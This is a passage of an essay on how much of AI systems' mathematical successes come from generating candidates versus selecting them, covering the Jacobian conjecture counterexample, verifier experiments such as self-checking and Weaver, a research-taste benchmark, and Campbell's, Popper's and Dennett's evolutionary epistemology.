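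Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why three freely chosen numbers are enough to describe all the inputs in that slice. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) has since given one that does not depend on a choice of coordinates. It builds on an account that Andy Jiang posted a day after the announcement, also with the help of AI.

A cruder shortcut, which needs no geometry, also narrows the search by using a symmetry of the map. Multiplying x by some number t, dividing y by t and dividing z by t² multiplies the three outputs by 1/t², 1/t and t. Someone who decided in advance to consider only maps with this symmetry would have to choose 26 coefficients instead of 360 and meet 36 conditions instead of 1,329. Guessing the symmetry takes under nine bits of information, because there are only 343 ways to choose three whole-number exponents between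 −3 and 3.

All the map's coefficients are whole numbers between −12 and 12. The table gives the number of bits needed to find this map under four ways of guessing coefficients in that range.

| Way of guessing | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| All 360 coefficients | 1,672 |
| Only 16 non-zero coefficients, placed anywhere among the 360 | 164 |
| The 26 coefficients that the symmetry permits | 121 |
| The same, but guessing two of the polynomials and solving for the third | 74 |

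The last line is possible because the determinant is linear in each polynomial, so once two are known, routine algebra gives the third.

The answer is the same in every row, but the bits needed fall from 1,672 to 74. A count of the bits the generator supplied is therefore incomplete without saying what the generator is being compared with. The table also relies on hindsight, since the range of −12 to 12 comes from looking at the answer. In another respect the figures are too high, because they are for hitting one particular map when any counterexample would have done. Gao credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples a day after Alpöge's post.

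In the strictest sense, the answer contains almost no information beyond the question. A short program could list every polynomial map with whole-number coefficients, test each one against more and more pairs of points, and eventually reach Alpöge's map without using any geometry, though it would take absurdly long. The bits in the table measure how much searching a generator avoids, which it can do by reasoning, remembering, or being told where to look.

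### How the model found it

It is unclear which of these happened, because there is little on record. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with prompting the question, and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote that, beyond the use of AI, it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example. Adamczewski and Bloom include the case among the successes they criticise for being announced without the number of attempts.

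Some readers suspected that the seed came from an older source. In an online discussion, j2kun quoted the claim that it was "almost certainly" a near-counterexample that the Russian mathematician Vitushkin built from rational functions, which allow division as well as multiplication. The quotation came from a conversation with Claude, so it is a model's guess and weak evidence of the seed's origin. If it is right, some of the missing bits came from the literature.

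The closest thing to a reconstruction is an amateur attempt by SonOfLilit, described in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*. SonOfLilit gave one copy of Claude Fable the answer and asked it to write a guide to finding the map without giving it away. A fresh copy then tried to follow the guide. The first copy removed details if the fresh copy succeeded easily and added hints if it failed. Eventually a fresh copy found the map from a guide whose advice included working in three variables, looking for a map that sends three inputs to each output, and building it from two simpler functions whose determinants cancel.

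This shows that the model can finish the solution when it is given hints about roughly where to look. It can't show that the original run reached the answer the same way. The hints came from a copy of the model that had seen the answer, and SonOfLilit kept adjusting them until one worked, which is itself generate-and-select with the solution already known. Each hint also replaces a large part of the search, so someone who had to discover all of them would be doing most of the work of solving the problem.

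The record is clearer for a result on a related problem. The Gaussian Moments Conjecture is a statement about averages of polynomials, and in 2017 Harm Derksen, van den Essen and Wenhua Zhao proved that it implies the Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture therefore meant that the Gaussian conjecture was false too. According to *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro was told in its prompt that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved and was asked whether a small counterexample to the Gaussian one might exist. It produced one in four variables with no further human help. Claude Fable 5 was shown that example and found one in three variables.

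The first prompt contained no formula, but it did include the fact that a counterexample existed. Without that information, mathematicians can spend years trying to prove a false statement. Reliably learning that a statement is false provides only one bit of information, but it can reduce the search by far more than one bit.

That may also be why the Jacobian counterexample looks easy in hindsight. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows how someone could reach a counterexample with only very elementary mathematics and no AI. Van den Essen wrote it after seeing the answer, so it is not evidence that the search was easy in June. It does suggest that specialists already had the techniques they needed but had no reason to look in the right place.

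### What hidden search can explain

Claude's full reasoning is not public, so a sceptic can reasonably ask whether the model just tried an enormous number of maps before giving one to Alpöge. Testing a trillion complete maps, which is probably far more than it did, would account for 40 bits, but even the easiest row of the table requires 74. Unless counterexamples are much more common in that range than anyone has shown, testing complete maps can't be the main explanation for how Claude found one.

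A more plausible kind of hidden search is harder to rule out. The model could have tried one structure, seen which coefficients did not vanish, changed the structure and tried again. Partial failures provide information, so the log₂ N limit does not apply to such a search. A human mathematician with a computer-algebra program would probably approach the problem the same way. If the model worked this way, there is no sharp line between reasoning and searching, and a count of final answers would miss nearly all of the selection.

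The arithmetic is fairly strong evidence that the success did not come from the final check alone, since something narrowed the space enormously before any check on the finished map. It is weaker evidence about what did the narrowing. The model is the obvious candidate, but the prompts also helped generate the map, and mathematicians wrote them. Without the transcript, nobody can divide the credit among the model's training, its reasoning in that run, and whatever Alpöge typed.

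Even if the model did all the narrowing, it may not have understood why the map works. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that one can check that the result is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." An explanation followed within days, some of it with the help of AI, and it was useful in the way one expects understanding to be. Gao used the geometric picture, in which the counterexample sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, to build counterexamples in every dimension above two. Someone who has only the original formula can verify it and make trivial variations on it, but has no obvious way to derive from it a new map that sends twelve inputs to a typical output.

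### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

The Jacobian result strengthened a suspicion that AI's successes in mathematics were all of one kind. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying in July that machines seemed to be getting very good at finding counterexamples. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divided AI's mathematical advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

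A counterexample can be a single short object that a computer checks quickly. Generating many candidates and testing them works best on problems of this kind. If a system's successes were confined to such problems, it would be more plausible that they came from selection rather than understanding.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers agreed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved by early August had been settled by counterexamples, but he pointed out that models could also prove difficult statements. Before building a theory on this pattern, he wanted a definition of a counterexample and a reason why language models should be especially good at finding them.

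"Finding a counterexample" is harder to define than it looks. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every odd number beyond some point is a sum of three primes. The negation is that beyond every point there is an odd number that is not such a sum. Formally, then, Vinogradov refuted a claim about every point by showing that it fails for one. Nobody would call that finding a counterexample, because his work went into proving something about every large odd number, and the point was a by-product of the proof. Gowers suggests asking which object in the statement the solver really had to work on.

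Counterexamples also vary greatly in how much work it takes to confirm them. Buzzard compared one that answered a question of Alexander Grothendieck's, which took about a thousand lines, with one for a question of Erdős's, which took about a million. Anyone can check the Jacobian map with a short calculation. A counterexample that takes a million lines of argument to confirm is much closer to a theorem, and trying objects until one passes would be a hopeless way to find it.

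Later counts have gone against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found no support for this suspicion. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues got a similar figure for OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. The two counts probably share some results, so they aren't fully independent.

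The share of successes that are counterexamples depends partly on how many of the attempted conjectures were false, so it is not a success rate. If only a tenth of the conjectures that models attempted were false, a fifth of successes being counterexamples would mean the models did better on the false ones. Binder's comparison with human results helps, since people also work on a mixture of true and false conjectures, and their share of counterexamples was slightly higher. Gowers was describing a handful of famous cases in early August, and his description may have been accurate at the time.

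The proofs are harder to attribute to selection than the Jacobian map is. One of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on a single line, and OpenAI's model proved that none lies beyond a certain distance from it. The 199-page proof has been verified in Lean. If each page contained only one yes-or-no choice that the model could not have settled by routine, choosing among a million finished proofs would still leave 179 bits for the generator to supply. OpenAI said the result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues took to mean much more computing than usual. But with a thousand times as many finished proofs, selection would supply only ten more bits. On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

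## What the selector contributes

Choosing among a million finished proofs supplies at most 20 bits of information, but those bits may be the hardest to obtain. In a 1908 lecture on how mathematicians work, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that anybody can form new combinations of known mathematical objects and that nearly all of them are worthless. He concluded that inventing consists of discerning and choosing among them.

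Poincaré then had doubts about the word "choose", because it suggests a shopper examining samples one by one, and a lifetime would be too short to examine them all. In his experience, the worthless combinations never came to mind. He compared the inventor to a second-round examiner who sees only the candidates who passed the first round. Much of the discernment he admired therefore happens before the inventor has any combinations to choose from.

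The poet Paul Valéry wrote that "it takes two to invent anything". One makes up combinations, and the other recognises which of them matter. Valéry thought that what people call genius belongs mostly to the one who chooses. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took up the remark in his essay "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away". According to a blog post on the essay, *behaviourism and the inner environment* (2006), Dennett's two inventors are parts of one person, who can test an idea in an "inner environment" more quickly and safely than in the outside world. Dennett added that generate-and-test is powerful only if the generator is already highly selective, a condition that recalls Poincaré's doubts.

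Whether a selection step counts as part of the generator therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. A mathematician who discards forty ideas and writes down the forty-first looks, from outside, like a generator that produced only one candidate. Judging how much a selector contributed requires first specifying which candidates it had to choose from.

### Where the selector's knowledge comes from

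Lean encodes the rules of logic, but not which theorems matter or how to prove them. When it accepts a proof, the generator has supplied the whole argument, so the success is evidence only about the generator. Together, they can produce proofs that nobody needs to take on trust, which the generator can't do alone. The main remaining risk, which Lean can't detect, is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended.

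A test suite contains the knowledge of whoever wrote it. Greenblatt filtered programs with about three tests per puzzle, which Chollet had written. A program that passes has handled the inputs the tester thought of but may fail on others. A generator that produces many programs can therefore produce some that pass every test in a small suite and still don't work. Passing is good evidence about the generator only if the tests cover the ways a program is likely to go wrong. Whoever wrote the tests may also have done part of the solving, for instance by noticing an awkward case that the program then had to handle.

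Much of a human judge's knowledge is not written down. If an editor picks one good poem out of 500 that a model wrote, the result may show more about the editor than about the model. One test is to replace the editor with a random draw or with other readers, using the same 500 poems. The editor added little if a poem drawn at random is usually good, and a lot if other readers keep picking bad ones.

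A learned scorer is a model trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is good. It may have learned what makes answers right, or only what right answers in its training data tended to look like. Either could produce success on familiar problems, so such success is weak evidence about which the scorer learned. The scorer and generator may work well together on those problems but fail when the problems change.

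If the generator also acts as the selector, all the knowledge comes from one model, so a success is evidence about that model in both roles. But a misconception that leads the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to judge that answer correct.

Majority voting needs no knowledge of the problem. It returns the generator's most frequent answer, so it succeeds only when the generator already produces the right answer more often than any other. This makes it a useful baseline, because a selector that does better on the same candidates has probably added some knowledge of its own.

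### When good candidates are rare

How reliable a selector's choices are depends on both its error rate and the fraction of candidates that are right to begin with. Suppose a selector passes every right candidate and 1% of the wrong ones. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is right, then out of 100,000 candidates it passes all 100 right ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the candidates it accepts are right. If half the candidates were right, it would accept 50,000 right ones and 500 wrong ones, and about 99% of those it accepted would be right.

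In general,

share of accepted candidates that are right = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all candidates that are right, s is the chance that the selector passes a right one, and f is the chance that it passes a wrong one. Passing the selector multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by s ÷ f. This is a likelihood ratio, as in the calculation about careless and lucky solvers, but now the correctness of a candidate is in doubt. The selector in the example multiplies the odds by 100, which is plenty if they start even and far too little if they start at 999 to 1 against.

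| Share of candidates that are right | Accepted ones that are right, if f = 1% | Accepted ones that are right, if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The formula does not include the budget because doubling the number of candidates doubles both the correct and the incorrect ones that pass the selector, leaving their proportions unchanged. Wrongly rejecting good candidates does less damage than wrongly accepting bad ones. If a selector misses half of the correct candidates, doubling the budget lets through as many correct ones as before, although their share of the accepted candidates drops from 9% to 5%.

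Checking everything twice helps a lot if the errors are independent. A second check with a 1% error rate would raise the 9% to 91%. But wrong candidates often pass because they contain a persuasive mistake, and the selector will probably miss it again on the second check.

The bottom row of the table shows why Lean matters so much for open problems. If a model finds a valid proof once in a million attempts, a reader who wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs will accept about 10,000 of them for each good one. Lean so rarely accepts a bad proof of the formal statement that the one good proof is usable.

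### A model that checks its own answers

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) used one language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for both of Valéry's jobs, generating and choosing. Gemini wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked every solution 50 times. For each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, searched for errors, and judged whether the solution was correct. They selected the solution with the highest average score across its checks. If the top solutions had similar scores but different answers, Gemini compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

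Gemini generated 200 solutions to each of 15 problems from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. It got 1 problem right on its first attempt, 4 by majority vote and 8 by checking its own answers. At least one of the 200 solutions was right for 11 of the problems, so self-checking missed 3 of those. On 140 logic and spatial puzzles, Gemini got 63 right on its first attempt, 75 by voting and 97 by self-checking. The gain over voting was much smaller on 500 easier mathematics problems, where voting scored 460 and self-checking 467. All these figures come from single runs, because the checking alone cost about $650 for each AIME problem.

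A selector can find a right answer that a majority vote would miss, as one AIME problem shows. Of Gemini's 200 solutions, 124 gave the wrong answer, 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. Sampling more solutions would have made the vote more certain to choose the wrong answer. But the solution that reached 601 scored 98% on the checks, and no solution that reached 1 scored above 36%.

Gemini picked the one solution that reached 601, the right answer, because the checks produced a graded score as well as a pass or fail, and that solution scored highest. A pass or fail alone would probably not have singled it out. On an earlier year's AIME problems, Zhao and colleagues found that the checks passed about 7% of wrong solutions. At that rate, about 14 wrong solutions would have passed too.

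Zhao and colleagues also kept Gemini Pro's solutions and changed the checker, which separates the selector's contribution from the generator's. Majority vote got 75 of the 140 puzzles right. Selection by Gemini Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, got 84, and selection by Gemini Pro got 97. The 13-puzzle difference between Flash and Pro came from better checking, since Gemini Pro wrote the solutions in both cases.

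Comparing candidates also helped the checker. The point where two solutions diverge is a likely place for a mistake, and models find mistakes far more easily when they are told where to look. Without the pairwise comparisons, self-checking scored 457 on the 500 easier problems, which is below the majority vote. Among problems with at least one right solution, accuracy rose as the pool grew, although Zhao and colleagues had expected the additional wrong solutions to make choosing harder. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right solution whose reasoning is clean enough to pass 50 checks.

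### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between pass@k and the accuracy after selection. It measures how often a model produced a right answer that the selector failed to choose. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues measured this gap in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2026). They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

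Llama's first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and at least one of its 100 answers was right 91.9% of the time. Majority voting scored 72.2%. Self-verification scored 66.9%, slightly worse than taking the first answer. Self-verification therefore does not dependably improve a model's results. It worked for Gemini with long, carefully designed checks, but a model that judges poorly can reject its own correct answers.

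Saad-Falcon and colleagues got much further by combining 33 imperfect checkers, some of them learned scorers and others language models acting as judges. A plain average works badly because the checkers' success rates differ by up to 37.5 percentage points and the poor ones drag down the rest. Weighting them properly seems to require an answer key. Their method, Weaver, mostly avoids the need for one by looking at how often the checkers agree. If the errors of two checkers are independent, then

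P(both pass) = P(right) × s₁s₂ + P(wrong) × f₁f₂

where s and f have the same meanings as before. Suppose half of the answers are right. Two checkers that flip coins will both pass an answer 25% of the time. Two that are each correct 80% of the time will both pass it 34% of the time. Agreement above the coin-flip rate is therefore a sign of accuracy, and with three or more checkers the rates for each pair are enough to estimate how good each one is. Weaver needs a few labelled questions only to estimate how many answers are right overall.

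Weaver scored 87.7%, which cut the gap from 19.7 points under majority voting to 4.2. Its weakness is that it assumes the checkers are independent. Checkers that accept the same wrong answers also agree with each other, and the equation treats that agreement as accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional checker helped less than the one before, and attributed this to shared biases on hard questions. They also report that Weaver performs poorly on very difficult sets with few correct answers, as the false-positive calculation would predict.

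In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (September 2026), Yue and Qu ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 441 problems, nearly all of which an existing solver had failed to solve. They compared selectors on the same pool of candidates, so any difference had to come from the selection. Their main selector was a vote that gave more weight to answers a trained scorer rated highly.

Going from 8 to 16 samples per problem raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, but accuracy after selection rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. The selector missed nearly all the right answers that the extra samples added.

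Yue and Qu traced much of the waste to problems with only one or two right answers among the 16. When three or more were right, the weighted vote chose correctly 76% of the time. With two, it did so 14% of the time. With one, wrong answers usually outvoted the right one, and the vote chose correctly only 5% of the time, less than the 6% expected from picking at random. Taking the single highest-rated solution did better when only one answer was right, at 15%, but worse when right answers were common. A larger generator raised the share of problems with a right answer in the pool by 2.8 points, but raised accuracy after selection by only 0.6 points.

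The three experiments are easier to compare by the share of the possible improvement each selector achieved. The possible improvement is the gap between the accuracy of a single attempt, which a random choice from the pool would match, and pass@k, which a perfect selector would reach.

| Generator and problems | Selector | One attempt | After selection | At least one right | Share of possible gain |
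|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 AIME problems | Majority vote | 7% | 27% | 73% | 30% |
| | Self-checking | 7% | 53% | 73% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, four benchmarks | Self-checking | 68% | 67% | 92% | −6% |
| | Majority vote | 68% | 72% | 92% | 16% |
| | Weaver | 68% | 88% | 92% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 441 geometry problems | Majority vote | 24% | 34% | 69% | 21% |
| | Scorer-weighted vote | 24% | 38% | 69% | 31% |

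The experiments use different problems and models, so readers can't use the last column to rank selectors across them. But within each experiment, the generator and problems stay the same, and the choice of selector makes a large difference.

The figures for "at least one right" may also overstate the generators' ability. Yue and Qu took 195 geometry problems for which the pool contained the right number. For each, they picked a well-rated solution that reached that number and had another model, GPT-5.4, judge whether the reasoning followed from the given facts. Without being told which answers were right, GPT-5.4 found 12 of the 195 solutions sound and rejected 181. A person who reviewed 20 of these verdicts agreed with all of them. About an eighth of the rejections depend on details that the text description leaves open, so some may be too harsh. Even so, most of these right answers seem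 to have come from faulty arguments. A perfect selector of answers would have kept them all, and the result would have been weak evidence that Qwen understood the geometry.

### Choosing without an answer key

All of these selectors had a right answer to find. Poincaré was interested in a harder kind of choice, in which nobody can write down what makes a candidate good. He thought the rules for such choices were so delicate that people feel them rather than formulate them.

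In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on choices of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the models had to say which one that researcher preferred.

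Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. The others scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly better than a coin flip. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers would score 77%. They noted that two of the models near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The gap between 60% and 77% matters more than it may seem, because picking the best of many proposals takes several correct judgments in a row. Suppose eight proposals are compared in a knockout tournament, and the judge is equally likely to be right in each comparison. A judge who is right 60% of the time picks the best proposal in 22% of tournaments, compared with 12.5% for a random draw. A judge who is right 77% of the time picks it in 46%.

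Some of the models' errors had little to do with the quality of the research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions, so it must have done much worse than chance on the other 18.

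An answer counts as right if it matches a researcher's opinion, because nobody ran the experiments to see which proposals worked. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered view. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is about ten points either way. The results are decent evidence that the models don't share these researchers' preferences, but weaker evidence that the models judge research poorly.

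Models look much better on tests that let them see what happens. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert attempts, reaching the same scores with less than half the experimental compute. Sherburn defines experimental taste by this kind of efficiency. But *TasteVal* supplied the problems and a target score, and every experiment gave the model new information, whereas in TASTE a model had to choose before anyone had run anything.

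Models seem to be weakest at choosing the problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, notes that even when AI can do all the safety research that has a numerical score, people still have to decide which scores are worth raising. In such cases, a person makes the hardest choice, which score to raise, before the seemingly automatic selection begins.

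### Is recognising a good answer a kind of understanding?

Gemini's choice of 601 is hard to explain without some grasp of the problem. It could not have relied on familiarity, because its usual answer was wrong. It worked through each solution and looked for the step that failed. Being able to explain why 199 attempts fail and one succeeds is part of what understanding requires.

But recognising a right answer can also take very little understanding. A lock accepts the right key, and anyone can check a finished sudoku, including people who could never solve one. Lean is better at recognising valid proofs than any mathematician. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a small model of about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores, and it kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy. This type of model rates text but isn't built to write answers. It seems more likely that right answers have a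 recognisable look, at least when they all come from the same generator, than that the small model understands graduate-level science.

The difference is who worked out what makes a candidate good. The rules of sudoku fully define a correct grid, and Lean's designers and users define what counts as a proof, so a checker can apply either criterion without grasping why a candidate works. Gemini had to work out what was wrong with each solution. A selector deserves more credit for understanding when it has to supply more of the criterion itself, provided it responds to the candidates' content. TASTE gives a simple check for this. A judge that changes its verdict when two proposals swap places is responding to something other than their content.

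A more demanding test is whether a checker can catch flawed reasoning in a solution whose final answer is right. Zhao and colleagues included such solutions in a set of hard cases for checkers. When simply asked to judge each solution, GPT-4o caught 22% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 33%, while random guessing would have caught 20%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, caught 80%. The models date from 2024, and the scores suggest there were only nine such solutions. Still, the test targets the right ability, because someone who understands a solution should notice when it stops making sense.

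Recognising a right answer can even be better evidence of understanding than producing one. A generator with 200 attempts needs to be right only once and may manage that by luck, whereas a selector has to settle on one candidate. A random pick from the 200 solutions would have had a 1 in 200 chance of finding 601, and choosing the most common answer would have missed it. One such case proves little, especially since Zhao and colleagues chose it as an illustration, but a selector that keeps doing this on new problems is not just lucky.

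That advantage disappears if someone tries many selectors and reports the best. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had 33 checkers that varied widely in quality. Picking the one that scored highest against the answer key would have been another round of generate-and-select, with the checkers as the candidates.

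## Evolutionary epistemology and whether selection can produce knowledge

A selector can itself be the product of earlier selection, as a checker would be if someone kept the best of 33. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, thought this was true of every selector and of every generator that does better than chance. In a 1960 paper on creative thought, and more fully in a 1974 essay, he argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on "blind variation and selective retention", which is generate-and-select with the selected results kept for later use.

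Campbell's 1974 essay gave evolutionary epistemology its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* separates two projects. One explains how evolution produced brains and other means of knowing, and the other treats the growth of theories as a kind of evolution. Campbell pursued both and claimed that the same process underlies them. If he was right, all knowledge comes from generate-and-select, and whatever GPT-4o knew about grid puzzles came from earlier searches.

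### Campbell's thesis

Knowledge, as defined earlier, requires a true belief with good grounds, but Campbell used the word for any fit between a system and its environment, including a bat's echolocation. He later became doubtful about this use. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, in an article published after his death, he limited the term to mechanisms that stand in for selection by the environment, such as vision. The philosopher Peter Munz, by contrast, held that every organism is a theory about its surroundings, so that a fish represents water.

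"Blind" needs some care too. A variation is blind if its being a good one did nothing to make it likelier to appear. It need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the horizon in a fixed order is blind, because the order has nothing to do with where the ships are. (Psychologists have since tried to measure how blind human thinking is in this sense.)

In *Without Miracles*, Cziko (1995) quotes Campbell on the three things the process needs: a way to introduce variation, a consistent process of selection, and a way to preserve or propagate what survives. Selection has to be consistent because changes in beak length, for example, would not accumulate if it favoured long beaks one year and short ones the next.

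Campbell added that variation and preservation work against each other. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, illustrate this with a salt crystal, which grows in solution only when the temperature is neither too high nor too low. If the solution is too hot, particles that land on the crystal do not stay attached. At absolute zero nothing moves, so no new arrangements are tried.

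The most original part of the thesis is a hierarchy of shortcuts, which Cziko explains with a blind man who has to find his way out of a strange house. With only his hands, he has to feel along the walls, tripping over furniture and perhaps falling down the stairs. A cane lets him probe the space ahead at less risk. A device that turned distance into a musical tone would give him something close to sight, letting him search the whole room while standing still. Campbell accordingly treated vision as a substitute for blundering about. Memory goes a step further by letting a customer in a piano showroom imagine the piano against each wall of a living room miles away, and reject one position because it would block the bookcase.

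Campbell called such substitutes "vicarious". By remembering the bookcase, the customer can reject a piano that wouldn't fit before the removers carry it in. He arranged these substitutes in ten levels: search without memory, echolocation, habit, instinct, thought that relies on sight, thought that relies on memory, imitation, language, culture and science. Each substitute stores the results of earlier selection, since eyes that misled their owners, for example, mostly died out. Each also carries out its own search, as the customer does in the showroom.

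### The regress argument

Campbell readily agreed that people rarely guess blindly, though this looks like a serious objection to his view. A mechanic, for example, doesn't examine the muffler when a car won't start. "That most hypotheses are wise, I have no doubt," Campbell wrote, but he wanted to know how they came to be wise in advance.

Bickhard and Campbell answer that, without selection, a process can meet a requirement only by luck or by guidance, which includes being aimed correctly beforehand. The guidance itself came from either luck or earlier selection. Traced back far enough, every explanation ends in luck or selection, and luck is a poor explanation of regular success. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* applies this argument to everyday problems, where a person's expectations about what will work are memories of earlier trials and errors.

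This is a good argument about where guidance came from, but a much weaker one about the guess someone is making now. Even if the mechanic's knowledge goes back, through teachers and manuals, to people who once fumbled with engines, the mechanic's next guess is still far more likely to be right than a random one, which makes it sighted rather than blind.

Campbell also argued that existing knowledge can narrow a search, but that "restraints on the search space do not explain novel solutions". If a generator's prior knowledge supplies 80 of the 100 bits that an answer requires, the other 20 have to come from trial and error, and on Campbell's view the advance in knowledge lies in those 20. The generator may therefore deserve most of the credit for the answer even though it guessed the new part.

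Deduction is an awkward case for Campbell's claim because it can produce new results without guessing, as when someone adds two large numbers that nobody has added before. Campbell had limited his claim to "inductive achievements", which excludes sums, but this limit risks making the claim true by definition. If "new knowledge" just means whatever existing knowledge could not reach, then people can only reach it blindly.

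Cziko answers this charge by arguing that the thesis could have been false. One can imagine a world in which prayer produced knowledge. More importantly, Campbell's claim contradicts many British philosophers, who believed that repeated experience stamps associations on a passive mind without any guessing.

Cziko also finds exceptions, which he calls instruction, where the environment shapes the result directly. A locksmith can push a brass blank into a lock and use the marks left on it to file a key that fits, without trying many keys. Cziko also counts backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, as instruction because it calculates which way to change each connection to reduce the error. He concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every mechanism that produces fit works by selection. This leaves the claim that any instructing mechanism must owe its own existence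 to earlier selection.

GPT-4o learned by backpropagation from text written by people who had already done a great deal of searching. Its proposals can be well informed and still fit the weakened claim, which is only that blind trials occurred somewhere in the history of the information. People who disagree about what deserves credit for Greenblatt's 50% can all accept that claim.

### Popper's conjectures and refutations

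Campbell wrote his 1974 essay for a volume on Karl Popper, the Austrian-British philosopher of science. He may have been too generous to Popper in it. His friend, the philosopher William Wimsatt, thought so, according to *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* (Thompson, 2026). Even so, his views and Popper's are closely alike. Popper held that scientists make bold guesses, try to refute them, and keep whatever has not failed yet, rather than collecting observations and generalising from them. He thought knowledge grew this way in every creature "from the amoeba to Einstein".

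An amoeba with a wrong expectation may die of it, whereas Einstein could write his expectation down, look for its faults and discard it if it was wrong. Popper considered this difference essential. In the terms used here, people can deliberately apply the selector to a candidate before the environment does.

Popper claimed less for selection than Campbell did. Campbell counted a retained variation as a gain in fit, and therefore in knowledge. Popper held that surviving a test did not even make a theory probable. Newton's physics passed severe tests for two centuries and then failed some. On Popper's view, a selector only removes errors. This seems too strict for Lean's check of a proof, but it fits test suites and Greenblatt's filter well.

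Popper also argued that knowledge can exist without a knower. He imagined a computer calculating and printing logarithm tables that no one ever opens. The tables, he said, contain knowledge in an objective sense, because someone could use them and they could turn out to be wrong. If he is right, generate-and-select can produce knowledge, since a correct proof is correct whoever or whatever wrote it. But knowledge in this sense does not require understanding, since the tables do not understand logarithms.

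### Dennett's tower

Dennett, who took up Valéry's remark about the two inventors, simplified Campbell's hierarchy in books published in 1995 and 1996. His "Tower of Generate and Test" has four floors, each housing a kind of creature that can test its options more efficiently than the creatures below.

Darwinian creatures are at the lowest level, and their genes fix what they do. If some are born to eat a poisonous berry and others to avoid it, the eaters die, and after enough generations the species avoids the berry, although no individual has learned anything.

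Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, learn from reward and punishment within a single life. If one eats a berry and feels sick, it avoids the next one. This is a great improvement, but it only helps creatures that survive their mistakes.

Popperian creatures can mentally test an action, such as eating a berry, before they take it. They have an inner model of the world that predicts what the action would do, and they can reject the action if the prediction is bad. The model has to be accurate enough for its predictions to be useful, and that accuracy comes from evolution or earlier learning.

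Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, are on the top floor. They use tools that others have made, and words are the most important of these. Somebody tells them that the berry is poisonous, so they rely mostly on tests that other people went through long ago.

### Competence without comprehension

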